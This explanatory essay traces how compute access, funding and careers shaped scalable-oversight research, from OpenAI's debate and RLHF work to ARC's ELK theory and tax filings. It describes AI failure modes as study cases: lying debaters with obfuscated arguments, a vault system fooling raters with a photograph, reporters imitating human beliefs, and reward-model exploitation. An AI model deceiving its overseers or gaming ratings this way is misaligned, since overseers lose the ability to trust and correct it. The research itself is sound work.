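# How compute access and institutional incentives split AI oversight research into theory and experiment

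## Two ways of studying oversight and what each one needs

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output unaided. Developers steer their models largely by having people judge the output, so training on such tasks may go wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers have approached the problem in two styles. Some look for a method that works in theory, even in the worst case they can imagine, before they test it. Others try methods on existing models and improve them from the results. A theorist needs little beyond a salary and time, while an experimenter may need paid participants, costly chips, or a company's permission to retrain its best model. This difference raises the question of whether researchers took up a style because they believed in it or because it was the one open to them.

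*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. The person who asked for the program could not tell whether it does what they intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. They could run it and look at the results, but they would miss a flaw that appears only under rare conditions.

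A milder form of this problem already exists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to reverse changes more often, so the code had not obviously got worse, but people had begun to stop reading it. Scalable oversight in the strict sense concerns a harder situation, in which a reviewer with plenty of time would still get the answer wrong.

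Developers usually steer models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind they rate highly. This works well when the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. But a rater who cannot follow a program the model wrote can only rate how the code looks, and training then rewards code that looks right.

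*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed keeping the human judge and changing what the judge sees. Two AI systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Training rewards each system for winning. If one debater calls the program safe, the other can point to the line that leaks a password, and the judge only has to understand that line and the replies to it. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

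*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. For example, a reviewer could ask one copy what a certain module of the program does and another whether two modules fit together, without ever reading the whole program. The model then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. As long as the team does somewhat better than the model alone, the model improves, and the next round begins with better copies. The quality of the results depends on how well the person splits the question.

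Neither proposal has a record of success in practice. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, has used such a protocol in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate or amplification would work on research tasks that are hard to supervise. Past success alone therefore can't explain why a researcher picks one style over the other.

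### Two standards of success

Theory-first research uses argument, counterexample and proof to look for an oversight method before testing it on models. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to do such work, set out its standard in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between proposing a training method and inventing a plausible story in which that method produces a model that deceives people and resists correction. He rejects the method if he finds one such story, even if he doubts it would happen. He also rejects a method if AI trained with it can't compete with AI trained without it.

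A system might choose plans by predicting what its cameras will show and having people rate the predicted video. If its model of the world is more accurate than the raters' own, it may find a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show a scene the raters like. Researchers can identify this problem without building the system. A method meets Christiano's standard when people have tried for years to come up with a story of how it could fail and cannot.

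Theory sometimes also yields theorems. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions grow. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed answer. It can settle every problem in PSPACE if it judges a debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. For example, suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes lie below some enormous number. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and her opponent Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test without counting all the primes. Irving and colleagues offer the result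 only as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real debaters will not play perfectly.

Empirics-first research tests oversight methods on existing models and uses the results to improve them. A method must make people or models measurably better at a task where somebody knows the right answers. Suitable tasks are hard to find because the supervisors must be unable to judge them, while the researchers must still be able to score them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) takes up a solution that Ajeya Cotra proposed and named sandwiching. The model knows more about the task than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants work with the model, without the experts' help, until they trust the result, and the experts then grade it. In one example from the paper, people without medical training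 try to get sound medical advice from a model that was trained on both good research and a lot of nonsense.

A method can meet either standard and still fail where it matters. Experts can check today's models, and a method that works under their eye may break on a model that they cannot check. Burns and colleagues point out that today's models learned from text in which people already perform at human level, so it may be easier to draw that knowledge out of them than to draw out something no person ever wrote. On the theoretical side, "plausible" has no firm boundary, and Christiano admits that the models in his failure stories are unrealistically simple. (He answers that a method which breaks on simple reasoning is unlikely to hold for complex reasoning.)

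He also did not think theory would be enough. He saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, and he expected applied work to eventually dwarf theory even if theory succeeded. The disagreement between the two styles is therefore partly about which kind of work to do first, and a theorist can move to experiments without changing any beliefs.

### What the work consumes

Theoretical research needs time, money for salaries, and help from colleagues who are good at finding counterexamples. It needs almost no compute, the processing power used to train, fine-tune or run models.

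Experiments with people require researchers to recruit, train and pay participants. Bowman and colleagues hired ten through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, assigned five to each of two tasks, and asked each person 100 questions. They set aside one unusually able participant from each group, so each result is based on four people. Using a weaker AI model as the judge would be cheaper, but it may change the result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, and AI judges showed no comparable gain.

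Experiments on models depend on the level of access, meaning what a researcher may do with a model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) distinguishes sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them, and adds a separate category for background information and related models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale of black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (a limited view inside) and white-box access (full access, including fine-tuning). The table matches kinds of access to oversight work.

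| Access | What the researcher can do | Oversight work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the outputs | Debates run by prompting; people questioning an assistant |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples or rewards | RLHF; amplification; training debaters to win |
| Internals | Read or alter the model's activations, the values it computes on the way to an answer | Looking for signs that a model knows its answer is false |
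| Weights | Run and change the model on one's own chips | All of the above, as far as compute allows |

Some experiments also need a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, which nobody could do through a chat window. Researchers also need money to make use of the access they have. One researcher Bucknall and Trager interviewed could not use open models, whose weights anyone may download, because fine-tuning the largest of them was too costly and complex.

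### The incentive explanation and its rivals

According to the incentive explanation, access, money and careers did more than beliefs about the problem to determine which method researchers used. If this causal claim is right, changing a researcher's available models, funding or employer should change their method even if their beliefs stay the same. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) makes the general version of this argument for computer science. She argues that ideas have sometimes won because they suited the available hardware and software, not because they were better.

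Incentives could work through four channels, of which access has the most direct evidence. Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all of them academics, said that access to models often determines whether a project goes ahead. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while a typical academic surveyed that year could use about four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI work) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

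Still, a researcher without access to one model can experiment on a smaller one instead of turning to proofs. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 5,889 accepted papers on large general-purpose models and found no strong link between computing resources and the method of study. The median paper used four GPUs, the same number the typical academic had. This suggests that having few GPUs does not by itself rule out experiments. The study is weaker evidence about theory, because Hao and colleagues sorted papers into algorithms, datasets, empirical studies and toolkits, with no category for purely theoretical work.

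Product and publication pressures also divide oversight research. *Bridging Boundaries* (2025) describes how, in the neighbouring field of online trust and safety, technology companies reward research that furthers their business, while universities reward publications, citations and grants. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that commercial incentives may keep companies from studying or publicising what would hurt their products. If the same holds for oversight, companies will probably favour methods that improve the model they are about to sell, and academics will favour work that reviewers are likely to accept.

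Budgets matter most for nonprofits, which can pay a few theorists for years with money that a large training run would use up quickly. Career incentives shape research choices more slowly, through the work that supervisors approve of and employers hire for. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies with human subjects in *Studying People to Study AI*. The main obstacles were time, funding and access to participants, but many respondents also reported tension with mentors and institutions.

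The competing explanation is that researchers acted on conviction, choosing a method because they thought it would work and then finding an institution to suit it. Christiano's essay seems to fit this. He wants a method that holds whatever turns out to be true of neural networks, and no experiment on a current model could establish that. But he also likes theory because it is quick, since thinking up one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. That reason is both a belief about method and a point about the effort research takes, and I doubt anyone could fully separate the two.

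Differences in skill are another possible explanation. People trained in complexity theory write proofs, good engineers run experiments, and both tend to go where their skills are useful. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers valued human studies less than others did, and they attribute part of the disagreement over these studies to low familiarity with the methods. But they surveyed people only once, so their results can't show whether training shaped the preference or the preference led people to the training.

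Timing, rather than institutions, may explain much of the split. Before about 2020, researchers had hardly any language models on which to test oversight. Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language in 2018, but they judged dialogue models too far from human performance and used images of handwritten digits instead. Sandwiching similarly requires a model that outperforms ordinary people on questions worth asking. If timing is the main cause, researchers at all institutions should have turned to experiments at about the same time, whereas if incentives are, those with good access should have done so earliest and most fully.

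Three questions help to tell these explanations apart in the history of a particular team:

- Did the method change when access or money changed, while stated beliefs did not? A yes favours the incentive explanation, provided that people whose access stayed the same did not make the same change in the same years. Otherwise better models may account for both.
- Did anyone with ample access choose theory? Each such person counts against the access channel and in favour of conviction or skill.
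- Did anyone without access still run experiments? If so, lack of access did not force people into theory, though it may have shrunk what they could test. Burns and colleagues note that their own set-up works with any pair of a weak and a strong model, so in principle a small laboratory could use it.

What researchers say about their own choices is weak evidence on its own, because they never saw what they would have done with another employer or ten times the chips. Belief in a method is also a more respectable reason for using it than a shortage of money, and someone who has spent years on a method has a strong motive to believe in it. The bias can also run the other way. The seven academics who told Bucknall and Trager that access decides their projects belong to a group that would benefit if companies opened their models. Their testimony may well be accurate, but it needs support from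 evidence that doesn't depend on memory or self-interest, such as what people wrote before their circumstances changed, when they gained or lost access to a model, and what they worked on after they moved.

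## OpenAI's safety team before 2021: from human stand-ins to GPT-3

For about two years, OpenAI's safety team did theory and experiments side by side, often with the same people doing both. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei all worked there in 2018, when the debate and amplification papers came out. Christiano had come from the theory group at Berkeley (Bergal 2019, an interview with him), but he was also first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF. Team members shared an employer and could use the same models, so it is hard to attribute differences between them to access.

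Researchers first tested both proposals without language because the dialogue models of 2018 were too weak. Christiano and his co-authors tested amplification on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a short program in place of the person. Irving and colleagues tested debate with a game about handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. Two debaters saw the whole digit, named different answers, and took turns revealing pixels. With random pixels, the judge got 59.4% of the digits right. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the images. That rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its digit at the start.

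None of this bears on how people judge arguments. A human judge may lose track of an argument or believe whatever fits an opinion they already hold. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it in ordinary English before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. The team played the game only informally, and the honest player usually won. Because the debaters knew something the judge did not, they could stand in for superhuman AI without being cleverer than the judge, which let the team study how to supervise such AI before any existed.

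In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher then at OpenAI, made the general case for studying debate without machine learning, by having two people who know a subject argue before a judge who doesn't. Such experiments are useful because whether debate works depends partly on how people reason. Irving and Askell wanted help from people trained to run them, and OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists full time.

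OpenAI had plenty of chips by academic standards but still used people in place of machines in its debate experiments. This supports timing as an explanation, since more of the hardware available then would not have produced a machine that could debate.

### The human debates

A small group at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans ran the debates in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Christiano, Irving, Long Ouyang and Beth Barnes. Barnes had earlier been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist (Filan, 2021). In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the reasoning using the example of a layperson who hires a physicist. If the layperson pays according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy and wrong ones. A payment rule that gets honest answers from the physicist might also work as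 a training signal for a machine that knows more than its supervisors.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater defended the right answer and another a wrong one. Judges had ten minutes to read the debate, and the target was for them to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time.

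That target replaced a more conventional design. The group had first planned to show transcripts to many online workers and statistically compare their accuracy with and without a debate. But the workers rushed, and the debates still did not work reliably with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. Barnes and colleagues decided that a small statistical edge was not worth measuring, because honesty should win almost every time if it has the built-in advantage the theory predicts.

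Dishonest debaters found ways around the rules by ignoring awkward questions or pretending not to understand them. OpenAI's safety team responded with a stricter format in which each round focused on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then made vague statements early on and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent, frozen at the moment of the original statement and unaware of what had been said since. With human players, a teammate could stand in for the copy. A liar then had to decide every detail in advance or risk a contradiction that the other side could quote to the judge.

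The few researchers who had devised cross-examination to deal with evasive people also used it to prove a stronger theorem. The 2018 result was that ideal debate reaches PSPACE, and the group proved that cross-examination extends it to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The researchers could not solve the next problem. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

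They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a computer can easily show to be composite but that nobody knew how to factor. Suppose the debate is over whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The liar picks some number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring the number. The liar can split each claim again and again, and almost any piece the judge checks will be true. The liar can likewise claim that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

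Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The honest debater had no such explanation for the physics questions. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. The liar picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues from it as though it were established. After enough repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

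This undercuts the hope raised by the complexity results, which assume debaters with unlimited computing power who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited, judges can trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing resources to verify, so both sides might as well write out their whole argument and have a checker go through it. They thought many important decisions would rest on arguments too large for that.

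The human debates are limited as evidence because the researchers wrote the rules, knew the debaters, judged for themselves when a format had failed, and did not report how often liars won. They acknowledge that Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, but the debates showed that people could regularly produce such arguments in ordinary language, and that these looked much like honest ones. A small sample is enough to show that the trick is possible, but not how often it would defeat trained AI debaters, and the researchers made no claim about that.

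Barnes and Christiano concluded that the remaining questions suited "ML experiments or theoretical research" better than further work with people. One of these was when to trust what a model has learned from data but cannot justify step by step. So the human debates ended with a reason to go in both directions. (Irving later came back to obfuscated arguments with new theorems, at DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.)

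### Irving leaves and the models arrive

Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019, which left Christiano managing the alignment team. In an online question session, *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher* (2021), Christiano said he would probably have returned to theoretical work sooner if Irving had stayed. The vacancy had kept a theorist in charge of an applied team, an outcome one would not have predicted from incentives or conviction.

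Irving next persuaded DeepMind, his new employer, to build the models that his method needed, which fits poorly with a simple incentive explanation in which researchers adopt whatever method suits their employer's models. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety there at the time, recalls in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about human-level AI mostly expected it to come from agents acting in virtual worlds. Irving argued that text already held the knowledge of people who live in the real world, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

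At OpenAI, Amodei led the push from GPT-2 to GPT-3, arguing that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with people. Irving agreed. Ngo cites Irving's recollection, from a book on DeepMind, that the team had struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed this strategy internally. If so, two leading members of the same team, with the same compute access, disagreed about whether to seek more. Access shaped the team's work, but some members had also pushed for that access.

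OpenAI's safety team began shifting to language models before the human debates had failed. In September 2019, while those debates were going on, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, including Christiano and Irving, published work applying RLHF to GPT-2. A larger summarization study followed in September 2020, three months before Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. Their finding can't have caused the shift, though it may have removed a reason to return to human debates.

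Many of the people who worked on the debates went on to work on language models. Ouyang, who had helped run the debates, became first author of the InstructGPT paper, and William Saunders, who had built the debaters' web interface, worked on WebGPT.

### Four projects on language models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and a second model learned to predict their choices. The summarizer was then trained to write summaries that the second model predicted people would prefer. Readers preferred the results to summaries written by the original posters. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, which a well-funded university group could manage but a group with four GPUs could not.

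People can judge a summary of a short post, so the study did not test oversight of tasks beyond human ability. It did test the signal that debate and amplification would also rely on. When the researchers trained the summarizer too hard to get high predicted ratings, the predictions kept rising while people liked the summaries less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and usually a severe critic of such work, praised the researchers for anticipating and measuring this breakdown, according to a comment under Ngo's post. Most of the training method for InstructGPT, a later OpenAI product, came from this study.

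*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to the theory. A fine-tuned GPT-3 summarized a novel passage by passage, then summarized the summaries until it had covered the whole book. Raters could judge each step without having read the book. Amplification depends on splitting tasks in this way, and here the method was applied to a job that would take a person many hours to check unaided. The results were mixed. People who had read the books gave the best model's summaries six out of seven about 5% of the time, and five out of seven about 15% of the time. A summary can be accurate at every step and still miss what matters in a novel, because what matters often becomes clear only across chapters. The work had little commercial benefit beyond practice in training GPT-3 on human ratings.

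WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave versions of GPT-3, up to the full 175 billion parameters, a text-only web browser and trained them to answer questions with quotations from the pages they found. Raters could check a claim against its source instead of relying on their own knowledge. Debate rests on a related idea, that a judge does better with well-chosen evidence, but WebGPT had no opponent to point out what a quotation left out. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task. Ngo remembers the project's leader, John Schulman, presenting it as alignment work, arguing that models which look things up will be more honest. It was also a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, which a researcher from the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

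InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was the most commercial of the four. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then applied RLHF using the contractors' rankings of the model's outputs. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers. The project was a modest test of oversight theory because it mostly used tasks that contractors could judge, and it served mainly as a baseline for harder methods.

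The team's main advantage was having a finished model it was allowed to change. By the team's figures, the oversight step, fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT with RLHF, took about 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Outsiders could buy queries to GPT-3 from 2020, but they could not retrain it this way, and few could have paid to build their own.

### The dispute over RLHF

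Ngo argues that the engineering diverged from the theory almost immediately. In his account, amplification and debate served as the justification for projects that differed little from what a far-sighted person trying only to make AI more capable would have done. He points out that Christiano's case for amplification relied on imitating people being safe, whereas these papers added RLHF because it improved performance. He knows of only two attempts at scalable oversight inside OpenAI that were more principled, and neither got very far.

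On the research, he is largely right about InstructGPT but too harsh on the book summarization work, which tested amplification's central assumption and reported a middling result. His account of motives is harder to assess because he joined OpenAI only in 2021, so he tells much of the earlier story secondhand, and because he says he no longer takes people's stated reasons at face value.

Sam Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, answered in the comments that the simple method has to come first. If debate seemed to work, researchers without an RLHF baseline could not tell whether the arguing had helped or only the human ratings had. This is a sound point about experiments, but it justifies building a baseline more than shipping one. Marks acknowledges that he does the kind of work Ngo is attacking.

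Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is some form of training on human ratings, perhaps with AI help. He expects simple versions to fail, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model might behave well until it can do irreversible damage. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling RLHF a "basic solution", which he argued would free researchers to work on harder problems such as debate. He denies that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He also thinks RLHF research did little to speed up AI, since imitation learning worked nearly as well and others would soon have adopted RLHF anyway.

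Some critics reject the technical premise. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that RLHF, amplification and debate all reward whatever people find convincing, whether or not it is true. If that is right, RLHF was a first step towards methods with the same defect. Defenders of debate would answer that an opponent can expose a convincing falsehood, but the opponent can't do this when the argument is obfuscated.

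The sharpest reply to Christiano concerned ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months before his essay. Ngo credits it to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared. Habryka argued in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something equally good without him. Another commenter objected that if the work would have happened anyway, it can't have done much good either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and differently, matters. But that applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the argument depends on how large each was.

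The evidence on the size of RLHF's effect is poor. Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano, but he wrongly describes the 175-billion-parameter model as having already had supervised fine-tuning. It was the original GPT-3, so the comparison mixes the effect of the contractors' written answers with that of their rankings. Between models of equal size, raters did prefer RLHF to supervised training alone, but by a smaller margin. Barnes suggested that the headline result was inflated because the model had been trained to please the same raters who judged it. Ngo conceded that this might shrink the effect a good deal, although the InstructGPT team had found similar preferences among raters who supplied no training data. Ngo and Habryka also cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose early answers were notoriously erratic, as an example of what ChatGPT would be like without RLHF. Habryka's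 argument relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Even using Habryka's figure of $10 billion in investment, Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI progress by only one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would go more directly towards human-level AI than most investment does, and he saw some chance that competition between companies would make the effect much larger. Both were estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT, and neither had a way to settle the question.

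Ngo's explanation for all this is that people, himself included, wanted to work somewhere prestigious and well paid, and then did what their colleagues there approved of. One commenter replied that this makes it surprising that Christiano and Jacob Hilton of the WebGPT team both left OpenAI for a small theory group. Ngo answered that people get most of what such a company offers within a few years, so leaving fits his view too. But these careers cannot be evidence for his view if it fits both staying and leaving. Christiano's own explanation was that he had always expected to return to theory, which is easier to check by looking at the organisation he founded.

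## The Alignment Research Center: theory on a small budget

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where he at first worked alone. According to the EA Forum, he announced it on 27 April, after three months of planning, paperwork, some theoretical research and time off. He hoped to build a small team of theorists. He also expected to try the team's methods on real models, perhaps quite soon, and to help the leading AI companies adopt them.

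In his online question session later that week, Christiano said he had left largely to work on conceptual and theoretical problems, and that OpenAI was not the best place for this. He also had less to gain by staying, because many of the colleagues he used to talk to had left around the same time. Their departures had unsettled OpenAI's safety work, so it seemed a good moment for his team to change managers, though he added that this "might have been a rationalization".

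Only his wish to do theory is about research method. His other reasons are about the workplace. They count as incentives in a broad sense, but none involves a shortage of models or chips, and the team he was leaving could retrain GPT-3.

He still valued experiments too. He wanted strong teams at the companies to apply the best available methods to the newest models, and he had spent much of his time at OpenAI starting such a team. He still recommended that team, by then led by Jan Leike, to applicants. He thought developers might fail at alignment by doing a poor job under time pressure, even if the problem turned out to be fairly easy. If it was hard, somebody would still have to test the theorists' ideas and put them into practice.

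Christiano gave a 50% chance that someone could develop an algorithm that looked, on paper, as if it should simply work for aligning powerful systems. He thought most of his community considered this unlikely but were happy for him to try. The conviction explanation depends on a belief like this, specific and unusual among his peers. But he stated it three months after leaving, when he already had a reason to hold it.

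### A diamond in a vault

ARC's first report was *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. It presents Christiano's search for failure stories as a game in which a builder proposes training schemes and a breaker describes a world where they go wrong.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. As in the earlier example of camera tampering, a network called the predictor predicts the video each plan would produce, and the system picks the plan whose video the owners like best. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens, so that the video looks perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor probably had to represent the thief and the photograph somewhere in its activations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report information like this from its activations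 when its human raters could not tell what happened.

The builder first proposes training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The owners train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. The breaker replies that two very different reporters would get full marks. One finds the predictor's own record of the diamond and translates it into words, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If the owners are right about every training case, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training and differ only once the photograph goes up, so training can't separate the translator from the other reporter.

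The builder can try to tip the balance in several ways:

- **Help the owners.** They could have more cameras, more time and AI assistants. But the second reporter would then learn to imitate better-informed owners, and a clever enough plan could still fool them.
- **Favour simple reporters.** If the predictor describes the world much as people do, translating is easy and imitating a person is complicated. The breaker answers with a predictor whose concepts are so foreign that translating them takes the more complicated network.
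- **Favour fast reporters.** Imitating a person means repeating that person's reasoning, whereas a translator may only have to look something up. With foreign enough concepts, though, the looking up could take longer than the reasoning.

This work needs only people who are good at thinking of objections. With a large computing cluster, ARC could have trained a bigger predictor, or trained a reporter on more examples, but more examples don't help when both reporters agree on all of them. An experiment could usefully show which reporter a particular network learns, but it would not answer the breaker, who only has to describe a plausible future network that learns the wrong one. More computing power would therefore have been of little use at this stage, given the question and Christiano's standard for an answer.

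Other researchers can reasonably reject the standard. If neural networks develop roughly human concepts, translation is easy and a fairly crude method may be enough. Christiano said in 2021 that people "with a more experimental bent" tend to be more optimistic. They expect a network's knowledge to be less foreign, people to be able to verify more of it, and improvised fixes to be more likely to hold. He thought these intuitions were consistent with each other but that nobody had written them up well. Theorists and experimenters therefore tended to expect different things of neural networks, which supports the conviction explanation, unless each group had come to believe what suited its work.

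### Paying for ideas

ARC offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ELK proposals that could answer the known counterexamples or open a new direction, according to Kindora, a database of grant-makers. The winners met for a week-long retreat. In 2022, according to Intellispect, which republishes charities' tax filings, ARC paid $257,000 in grants to individuals and to recipients abroad, most of it probably prize money. It spent $21,709 on information technology and more than twice that on travel.

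Prizes suit this kind of research because entrants need no equipment and the sponsor pays only for ideas it likes. A similar contest for experiments on a frontier model would have excluded most entrants, who could not retrain one. ARC offered another prize in 2023, of $5,000 for solving two problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, or for proving that the problems are hard.

The contest did not solve ELK, and ARC's theorists turned to a more basic tool. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which they released in 2022, introduced the heuristic estimator. The idea resembles how mathematicians estimate answers they cannot yet prove. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If two numbers that differ by two were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about one case in 190. But the two numbers are always both odd or both even, and allowing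 for this doubles the estimate. Allowing for divisibility by three lowers it, and further corrections bring it closer to the truth. A heuristic estimator would treat a neural network the same way, assuming that the quantities inside it are unrelated until someone points out a reason to think they are linked.

Such an estimator might help with the vault. On an ordinary day, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If ARC could explain how the predictor produces that picture, it could check whether a new plan leads to the same picture for the same reason. With the photograph in front of the camera, the reason would be different.

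### What the tax filings show

US charities report their finances to the tax authorities each year on Form 990. The figures below come from ARC's returns as they appear on Grantable for 2021, Intellispect for 2022, and Siviq for 2023 and 2024. The last two columns leave out management and fundraising.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Theory programme | Evaluations programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.48M | $0.15M | no separate figure | none yet |
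| 2022 | $4.47M | $1.43M | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| 2023 | $10.04M | $6.27M | $0.94M | $4.16M |
| 2024 | $5.22M | $9.05M | $1.88M | $6.64M |

The jump in 2023 came from a project that had little to do with ELK. In 2022 ARC had hired six people to find out what the most advanced AI systems could do. Beth Barnes, who had worked with Christiano on the human debates at OpenAI, led the project. In 2023 her team developed ways to test AI agents on realistic tasks and tried them on unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Donors paid for this directly. Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists a $1.85 million grant for the evaluations team from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. That grant was almost twice what ARC spent on its theory programme that year.

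The project finished splitting off in May 2024 and became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). ARC's only large grant that year went to METR and was worth $4,553,935, nearly all of it in cash. The grant explains why ARC appears to have overspent heavily in 2024. Without it, ARC would have spent about $4.5 million and finished the year some $0.7 million ahead. About $2.1 million of that spending was on evaluations, slightly more than ARC spent on theory in the whole year, even though the evaluations team finished leaving in May. According to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, an entry in ProPublica's database of charities, METR spent $8.2 million in 2024. That is more than four times what ARC spent on theory.

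ARC appears to have spent only a small part of this money on computing. Its spending on information technology rose from about $22,000 in 2022 to $638,000 in 2023, according to Siviq's copy of the return, but that was a tenth of the year's expenses. Pay and benefits took more than half, and ARC spent another $1.1 million on research contractors. The technology figure may understate how much computing ARC used, since it also received $484,474 in non-cash gifts, which could have included credits for using models or servers. Even if the technology spending and the gifts were all for computing, the experimental branch was expensive mainly because it needed so many people.

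The filings show roughly what it cost a nonprofit to work seriously with frontier models, and that donors would pay for it. They do not compare theoretical and experimental approaches to the same problem, because Barnes's team measured what models could do rather than testing ways to supervise them.

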